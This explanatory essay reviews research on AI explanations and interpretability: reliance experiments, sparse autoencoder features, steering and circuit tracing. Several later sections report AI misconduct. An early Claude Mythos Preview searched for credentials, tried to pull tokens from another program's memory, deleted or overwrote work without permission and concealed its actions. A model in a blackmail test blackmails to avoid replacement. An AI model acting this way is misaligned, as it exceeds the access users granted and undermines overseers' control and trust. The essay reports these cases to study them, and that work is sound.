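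Someone can also design an explanation to mislead. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender, among other things, to classify defendants as risky or not risky for bail decisions. They then searched for simple rules that would imitate the model's outputs without mentioning race or gender. The standard test of such an imitation is fidelity, which for a yes-or-no model is the share of cases in which the rules and the model agree.

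Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading. Suppose that five postcodes in a bank's data contain everyone from one ethnic group and nobody else. If a network refuses applicants because they belong to that group, an explanation based on those postcodes will still match every decision. Fidelity measures only whether the outputs match, so it can't reveal that the explanation gives the wrong reason.

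The researchers showed people with expertise in law and criminal justice either the model's actual rules or the imitation, which referred to prior jail terms and missed court dates but left out race and gender. Those who saw the imitation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. This is strong evidence that a selective explanation can hide a serious fault from the people best placed to object to it. But the comparison was with experts who saw the real rules, so it doesn't show that the imitation raised trust above what experts would have felt with no explanation. The researchers also measured trust in the system as a whole, not how many of its wrong outputs the experts would have followed.

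### Explanations from language models

Language models can write an explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied how 23 experienced quiz players used such explanations in two tournaments. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. In one round, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They first said nitrogen. One AI also said nitrogen, but the other reasoned correctly, miscounted, and said carbon with 93% confidence. The players kept their answer and were right.

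Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams did better than either the people or the AIs alone. They failed to take a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the opportunities and gave up a correct answer because of the AI in 1.7%, so underreliance was the more common error. Underreliance was far worse when one AI repeated the team's own mistake, with teams missing the right answer 64.5% of the time. When people and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence score to choose between their answers was barely better than chance.

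Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. However, the explanations weren't assigned at random, and an AI that cites the right clues may also be better in other ways. Players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, but those weren't the features that predicted whether the AI was correct. Quotations can therefore help readers who check them, but can also mislead readers who don't.

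The players were experts who enjoyed the task and wanted to win, so ordinary users might be less sceptical. The AI teammates used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

### What the averages show

The experiments in which explanations backfired might be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

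Adding an explanation to the AI's output made no significant difference to either result. This counts against the idea that explanations usually make decisions worse, but also against the expectation that they help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

A much stronger influence was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

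| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at identifying birds in photographs and spotting fake reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to believe the AI. Someone who knows birds can look at the photograph again and see that the AI is wrong, but people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't check the AI's answer this way.

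In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update to their work, on generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002).

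The new result could mean that explanations from language models are more useful than heat maps and lists of inputs. But the gain was also larger when the AI was better than the person, and in that situation explanations that only made people more likely to follow the AI would raise their scores too. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and don't claim that explanations caused the gain. To find out, someone would have to look separately at cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

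### Mazes, and the cost of checking

The clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from five maze studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

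In the first study, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but in the largest (50 by 50 squares), people who saw it followed fewer wrong suggestions. Tracing a highlighted line is faster than solving a maze of that size alone.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by writing the path as a list of directions (such as "left, up, right, up"). The list contained the same information, but participants had to trace each step themselves. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no different from having no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error hard to miss. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

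A further study changed the reward. In large mazes, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. In a simplified version of their argument, a person checks an answer when

q × d × B > C

where q is the chance she gives to the answer being wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal and correct the error, B is the value of getting the answer right, and C is the cost of checking. If she thinks one suggestion in five is wrong and is sure that a check would catch it, checking is worth 10 cents to her with the larger reward and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one.

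An explanation can affect both sides of this inequality. The highlighted path lowered C, and the blue line also raised d. But an explanation that merely sounds competent lowers q, because it makes the reader more confident that the answer is right, which gives her less reason to check. The same explanation could both encourage and discourage checking, and the net effect would depend on which was stronger.

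### Can the reader check the answer?

The best way to reconcile these results is to suppose that an explanation helps when it lets the reader verify the answer with less effort than working it out from scratch. The highlighted path did this in large mazes. In the quiz, a player who read that the AI had counted from boron to fluorine could repeat the count. Most of the other explanations described what had influenced the model and left the reader to decide whether that influence was appropriate.

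People could use the apartment formula to check that the model had added $350,000 for each bathroom, but not to check whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment. The highlighted words in the beer reviews showed what the AI had picked out, but readers still had to read the rest of a review to know whether it was positive. The student records in Spillner and colleagues' study posed a harder problem, because no amount of checking could establish whether a particular student would drop out.

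Only the maze studies tested this condition directly, and they used a task in which a path is either blocked or open. Applying it to the other studies is an interpretation made after their results were known. The condition also doesn't explain why the highlighted path did not measurably help in medium mazes, where it should have saved some effort, and Bansal and colleagues' exception for book reviews may have come more from easy questions than from the explanation.

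A loan officer can verify some parts of an explanation but not others. If the stated reason for a refusal is three changes of address, she can check the file and may find that the bank recorded one move twice. The explanation would then have led her to a real error. But if all three moves are genuine, she can't tell from the file whether they make this applicant likely to default. If the bank attached records of similar applicants and whether they had repaid, she would have something to compare the score with.

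None of these experiments gave people findings about a neural network's features or circuits, but the condition suggests that such findings would help a user most if they pointed to something she could examine outside the model. A statement about activations is harder for her to check than one about her own application, and even after checking it completely, she might still not know whether the answer was right.

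In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the more radical argument that the field should largely stop producing after-the-fact explanations for users, and that qualified experts should test AI outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. The bank could learn from such tests how often its network is right, and perhaps for which groups of applicants it fails. The officer still wouldn't know whether today's score is wrong, so she would need some way to check individual cases.

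### Making people decide first

Another approach keeps the explanation the same but changes when people see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and picked a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

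Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The others used one of three designs meant to make them think:

- They made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% in the three forcing designs combined. On the full task, which included choosing the substitute, the figures were 30% and 26%, not a significant difference. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or having to ask.

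When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still did worse than people with no AI. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI and 8% for those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately.

Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them. Since they did much better with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, and the reported averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who most enjoy mental effort gained the most on the full task.

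Other experiments also suggest that deciding first can help people correct a model's mistakes but can lead them to reject good advice. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, people estimated all the prices before learning there would be a model. Those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than people in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd apartments. Everyone in Spillner and colleagues' analysis also decided first, but they rejected about half of the AI's correct advice when it contradicted their choice. The longer they had spent on that choice, the less likely they were to change it. The quiz teams also decided first, and their main error was ignoring good answers.

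Deciding first therefore seems to replace some overreliance with underreliance. If a bank's officers are much worse than the model at predicting defaults, a rule that makes them stick to their own opinions could make lending decisions worse overall. Such a rule makes more sense where people are about as good as the model, or where following a wrong answer does serious and lasting harm.

Bansal and colleagues tested a milder version, in which the AI presented the case for its second choice as well as its first when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

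Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies. Attempts to improve reliance had positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies included novices, and only two included people who knew the subject or used AI regularly, so there is little evidence about what would work for professionals.

### Telling people about the model's limitations

Companies could also warn users. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, recruited to resemble the population in age, sex and region. Participants judged 15 predictions from an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map of the pixels that mattered.

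Before they began, participants received one of five introductions. The first group saw no example predictions. The second saw examples in which the AI was confident, the third saw examples in which it was unsure, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal, even though the skin was the same.

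Ventura and colleagues then compared participants' ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, such as its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases a participant had seen. A well-calibrated rating would be close to the measure. They found no reliable effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system. When participants rated individual predictions, the group that learned about limitations differed from the group with no examples on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy.

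This is weak support for disclosure. The fifth group received examples as well as the warning, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning, so the experiment can't show that the warning itself made the difference. It also measured only ratings, so it doesn't show whether participants would have followed fewer wrong predictions. Participants' answers about whether they trusted a prediction, found it trustworthy and thought it accurate were almost perfectly correlated, which suggests they barely distinguished between the three.

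The set of 15 cases that people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well they calibrated their trust in individual predictions, and the introduction added about 3%. A company's careful list of limitations may therefore influence users' trust less than the first dozen outputs they happen to see.

Ventura and colleagues expected people to become better calibrated as they worked through the cases, but found no sign of it. One likely reason is that participants never learned which of the AI's predictions were correct. The quiz players did find out how their answers had scored, and their teams' errors fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Loan officers are usually closer to the position of Ventura's participants, but a bank could have them practise on old loans whose outcomes it already knows.

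## What do named features show, and what do they miss?

Researchers usually find a feature first, as a direction in a network's activations, and name it afterwards from examples of the text that activates it. A loan officer who reads that her bank's network has a feature for insecure work will probably assume that the name is what the researchers found. Even if the name fits the examples well, she may learn little from it about how the feature affects an applicant's score.

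### From activations to names

To train a sparse autoencoder, the usual source of such features, researchers run a large amount of text through a model and record its activations at one layer. For each list of activations, x, the autoencoder calculates how strongly each of its features is active:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and the offset cᵢ determine what the feature responds to. A negative result becomes zero, which means that the feature is off. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations. It multiplies each active feature's direction, dᵢ, by its strength and adds the results to a fixed starting point, b:

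x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

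Suppose a model has only two activations, b is zero, and the activations at some word are 3 and 4. One feature per activation would rebuild them exactly, with strengths of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) would also rebuild them exactly, but with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If that combination is common in the text, training will tend to give it its own feature. The loss doesn't measure whether a person would recognise the feature as a concept, or whether the model uses it.

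In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features probably includes the inactive ones.

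To name a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what those passages have in common. They use language models for much of this work because there are too many features for people to examine. Finding a good name can take several attempts. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelt variable in a Python program. It was also active on similar bugs in other programming languages but not on misspellings in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. When they found that it responded to division by zero as well, they concluded that it represented a broad variety of errors in code.

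These checks show when a feature is active. To learn what it does, researchers hold it at a chosen strength while the model runs, an intervention called steering. When Templeton and colleagues held the code-error feature high, the model predicted an error message for a program that had no bug. When they set it far below zero, the model predicted what a faulty program would have printed without the bug.

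### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest recorded strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of the model with this feature turned up online for 24 hours, which let the public try steering for themselves. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If a user asked for a love story, it would write one about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

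This was good evidence for the name. The researchers had chosen it by reading text that activated the feature, and it correctly predicted what would happen when they forced the feature on in conversations unrelated to bridges.

Anthropic called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, and it was precise in that the researchers changed one known direction. But the effect spread to most of the model's answers, and setting a feature to ten times its maximum puts the model in a state it would not reach in normal use. In another study, Anthropic steered a model with 29 features, using factors from −20 to 20, and measured its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell more steeply outside that range, so strong steering can damage a model in ways unrelated to the feature's name.

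If the bank's analysts amplify the feature for insecure work and the network starts refusing every applicant, they have learned that the feature can cause refusals. To find out whether it caused the refusal of the woman with three changes of address, they would have to weaken it on her application and see whether her score rose above the cut-off.

### Where a name stops fitting

A feature's name is based on the text that activates it most strongly, so the name fits that text best. Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well text matched the names of four features, using about 1,000 activations. Text that activated a feature strongly matched its name well, but the match worsened as activations weakened. The bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure responded weakly to mechanical instructions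 about which holes to use. The researchers picked these four features because they were straightforward to interpret, so other features may fit their names less well.

Weak activation of a "deception" feature could mean that the text had something loosely to do with deception, or nothing at all. Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about this, since the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. But news stories that report an active "deception" feature seldom mention how active it was.

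A feature can also fail to activate when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring how often this happens, because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. They also found that some concepts have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that are rare in the autoencoder's training text are the most likely to lack a feature. So if no deception feature is active, that is weak evidence that the model is not deceiving anyone.

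Average scores can make a set of features look easier to interpret than it is in practice. In a March 2025 report on their own research, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that the usual average counts every feature equally, even though some of the hardest features to interpret are active on more than 10% of tokens. Someone who types a sentence into an online feature browser will see those features repeatedly. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

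### Another run, another set of features

One well-trained autoencoder might find a feature for insecure work in the bank's network while another does not, so the feature may not be a fixed part of the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers that training started from. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

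The number of features found for a concept can depend on the size of the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven in the largest, with the features becoming more specific as their number grew. There is no reason to think that any one of these counts is correct, so a report that a model "has a feature" for something partly describes the autoencoder.

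More recent work suggests that the disagreement between runs is less serious than the 30% figure implies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. They still reflected real structure, because different runs found the same small group of dimensions and divided it up differently, as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. A researcher who announces a striking feature can therefore check whether it reappears in a second run.

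### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to Pythia, a family of open language models, and to copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features, then used its descriptions to judge which highlighted words had activated each feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, but in the smallest models they worked less well for the random copies.

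A random network can still produce readable features because it treats the same word similarly each time. Most words are rare, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature for "bridge" in a network that has learned nothing about bridges. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random starting vector, and the scores fell to about chance.

The scores missed a difference between the trained and random models. In the later layers of the trained models, features became less tied to single words, while features in the random copies did not. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the scores are inadequate, and say that trained models may well contain meaningful features. The evidence for the Golden Gate feature is stronger than those scores. The feature was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had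 been trained only on text. There is no reason to expect a network with random settings to respond in the same way to a Greek sentence and a photograph.

Méloux and colleagues, who compared such findings to the dead salmon in the brain scanner, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, after randomising its settings. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. The usual statistical correction for making many comparisons would remove the correlations but not the probe's success, because the words of a review reveal its sentiment even after a random network has scrambled them. Comparing a model with a randomised copy accounts for this. When Méloux and colleagues tried it with probes, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

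Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. On the standard tests, the restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Autoencoders with random parts |
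|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling because it measures a kind of steering, which is supposed to be the stricter test. However, a direction could count as "close to its random starting point" and still have a learned component three-quarters as large as the random one. Korznikov and colleagues required only a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The result shows that these tests cannot distinguish a full search for the right directions from limited adjustments to arbitrary ones.

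They also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features.

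### A simpler detector

Smith and colleagues tested whether features could do a useful job better than existing methods. The job was detecting harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 9B model, including requests hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful question in capital letters.

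A linear probe, which learns one weight for every activation from labelled examples, separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. On the new jailbreaks, it had a probability above 0.999 of rating a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one. No single autoencoder feature matched it, even on the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a detector built from a few meaningful concepts to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

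The autoencoder was partly at fault because it had discarded relevant information. A probe did worse on new requests when it used the rebuilt activations instead of the original ones. This and other negative results led the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks that had seemed to favour them.

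Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that this was the wrong test. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors, because the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He is right that the result doesn't show whether the features are real. But it does count against a claim companies might make to customers, that a monitor must be better because it uses concepts people can read. A bank that only wants to catch bad answers may do better with a probe, which doesn't explain them.

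### A feature for unsafe code

A feature's name can fit the text without revealing the feature's role. One example is in the system card (a document describing safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of users in 2026. An early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the necessary credentials were missing. When the model reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for login tokens and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and peaked when the model suggested reading the memory.

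When the researchers reran the session with the feature weakened, the model searched for credentials less and pursued the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature moderately also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

Astral Codex Ten's essay on interpretability, written for a wider audience, says that when Anthropic tried blocking the features for security risks and unsafe code, the model became "even more aggressive" because it could no longer think that something was a security risk and that it shouldn't do it. In Anthropic's reported experiment, weakening the unsafe-code feature made the model less aggressive. The essay's explanation resembles Anthropic's account of what happened when researchers strengthened the feature. Anthropic does say that such features encourage misbehaviour in some contexts and inhibit it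 in others, so blocking one could backfire somewhere, but the published result does not show this. Readers of the essay would correctly learn that a feature's name is a poor guide to its role, even though the essay misreports the result it uses as evidence.

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad, so strengthening it slightly evokes the action, while strengthening it a lot triggers a refusal. This fits the results in some other settings, where moderate strengthening did increase misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic also compared the feature with directions for emotions, and the ten most similar were all negative and intense, such as "disgusted" and "enraged". This is weaker evidence, because even the top three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's direction.

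A feature with nearly the same name behaved as its name suggests in Claude 3 Sonnet. When Templeton and colleagues held their "unsafe code" feature at five times its maximum, the model wrote code with a security flaw. The models and tasks were different, and the two features may have little in common beyond their names. Someone who knew only the names could not have predicted that one would lead to unsafe code and the other to a refusal.

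The names also encourage readers to draw conclusions about what a model knew. In the card's introduction, Anthropic writes that features for concealment and manipulation were active while earlier versions of the model hid what they had done, and that this indicates the model was aware its actions were deceptive. These activations are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a feature for concealment can also be active because concealment is the topic. Anthropic's monitoring system had to discard transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. Anthropic's detailed analysis is more cautious than the introduction. In the credentials case, it found signs that the model represented its actions as risky, but no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong.

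### "Desperate", "frustrated" and "relaxed"

For Anthropic's emotion vectors, by contrast, researchers choose an emotion first. They then derive a direction for it from stories about characters who feel that emotion, using a method similar to the one Karny and colleagues used for their persona vectors. The name is accurate to the extent that the direction distinguishes such stories, but it may not describe what the direction does when the model is working on somebody's code.

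"Desperation" is the best-known named feature. Astral Codex Ten describes a version of Anthropic's blackmail test in which the desperation vector rose as the deadline for the model's replacement approached. Strengthening that vector made blackmail more likely and strengthening a "calm" vector made it less likely, as people would expect from the names.

The Mythos experiments produced the opposite pattern. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which an early version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut each session off just before that point and had the model continue it with different vectors strengthened. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, and "frustration" and "paranoia" made them less likely. The positive vectors also reduced written deliberation before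 the model acted, while the negative ones increased it. Destructive actions also tended to follow higher positive and lower negative activations in sessions without steering.

Strengthening the calm vector seems to make a model safer in one test, but strengthening similar vectors makes a model more dangerous in another. Astral Codex Ten mentions both findings, but also says Anthropic thought Mythos was "frustrated" when it went looking for credentials. In its published account, Anthropic instead speculated that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk. When Anthropic strengthened the frustration vector in its study of destructive actions, the model became more careful. Frustration is still the more familiar explanation, because frustrated people do rash things.

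An emotion word can help researchers decide what to test next, and it makes a result easier to remember. But it also leads lay readers to predict the model's behavior from human psychology, and some of those predictions turned out to be false. It also suggests to them that the model feels something, which steering cannot establish. "A direction that makes the model deliberate less before acting" would be a less memorable name for the relaxed vector, but it would help a company identify the risk.

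### What features have helped people find

Defenders of features can reply that features don't have to be complete, unique or perfectly named to be useful. An autoencoder can reveal problems that nobody had thought of because, unlike a probe, it doesn't require someone to decide what to look for and collect examples of it. This helped Smith and colleagues in the same project that produced evidence against autoencoders. One of the features that best separated their harmful requests from their harmless ones responded to question marks. They then realised that only the harmless set contained questions, and corrected the data. They might never have noticed without the feature, although Kantamneni and colleagues caught similar faults with simpler methods.

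Anthropic used features in a similar way while training Mythos Preview. Its system flagged transcripts in which features for deception, cheating, distress and other worrying concepts were unusually active, and people reviewed the most concerning groups. In one flagged session, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the exercise had left it without a tool to do so, and it emptied the files instead. The feature that drew attention to this was labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Reviewers could read the transcript and find the bug without having to believe that the model felt guilty. As in the maze studies, the explanation helped because it pointed to something people could check.

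*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports the auditing experiment that Amodei described. The experiment is stronger evidence because the organisers had planted the flaw, a hidden objective, themselves. Some teams found it with the help of tools that included autoencoder features. But Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well, and concluded that the task had needed interpretability less than he had thought. Features might be more valuable to an auditor who has access to the model but not to its training data, and so cannot run such a search.

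Marks treats autoencoders as a way to group a model's activations so that the groups are roughly linked to its mechanisms. He never expected them to produce a complete list of the model's concepts, and he thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague version should be useful already. On this view, it matters that runs don't all find the same features, but much less than it would to someone who wanted a complete list.

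Newer methods also address some of the technical objections. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' easier artificial test, where all the features were equally common. Smith and colleagues largely eliminated constantly active features by changing the sparsity penalty to discourage them, which made reconstruction slightly worse. They also thought that Matryoshka autoencoders, a recent variation, had made substantial progress on absorption, a fault in which a general feature sometimes fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. In Korznikov and colleagues' harder test, however, the Matryoshka design was one of the three that recovered less than a tenth of the true features.

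When researchers steered Mythos in the session they wanted to explain, they found that strengthening a feature for unsafe code made the model refuse. Better autoencoders would not have shown this in advance. If the researchers follow Cammarata and read neurons directly, they will still have to test each neuron's name with the same kind of steering.

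## What does a traced circuit show, and what does it miss?

We can know that an accurately named feature is active without knowing what activated it or what it affected. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to identify those connections. Anthropic published the method in March 2025, on the same day as the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that made headlines. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method works and gives examples where it fails.

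### From a prompt to a diagram

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the model's MLP blocks. It takes the residual stream as input and predicts what the MLP blocks will output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. Both use a small number of active features. Each transcoder feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

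The substitute is imperfect, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each block's real output, y, and the substitute's version, ŷ, and add that difference back as an error term, e:

y = ŷ + e

They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, at the original model's values. The corrected substitute then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but "only on the given input" (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). This match is no evidence that the substitute is a good copy, because the output would still match if its features had captured nothing and the error terms supplied everything.

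With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature s has activation aₛ, and the connection from s to t has weight wₛₜ, then

influence of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

The sum of all the influences on a feature determines whether it is active. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5 and a connection of weight 0.4 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2. If other features contribute 1 and the error terms contribute 0.5, the total is 3.5. Researchers can say how much of this total came from "Dallas", but not what the error terms represent.

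An attribution graph shows each active feature as a point and each influence as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm keeps only the points with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues show the cost of this pruning for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Points kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
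| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to the important points comes from features the graph still shows. Error terms and anything the algorithm has pruned lower the score.

People then group the remaining features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. The neat diagrams in published accounts show these groups and usually leave out features that the researchers considered necessary but boring, such as those that activate when a prompt is about mathematics.

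At this point the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Batson noted that a model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have identified Texas first or memorised the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out which it did. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. Both paths led to features for saying "Austin".

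The interventions largely agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

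The swap is the most convincing of these results. If the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, changing the state halfway through the computation would be unlikely to produce the new state's capital.

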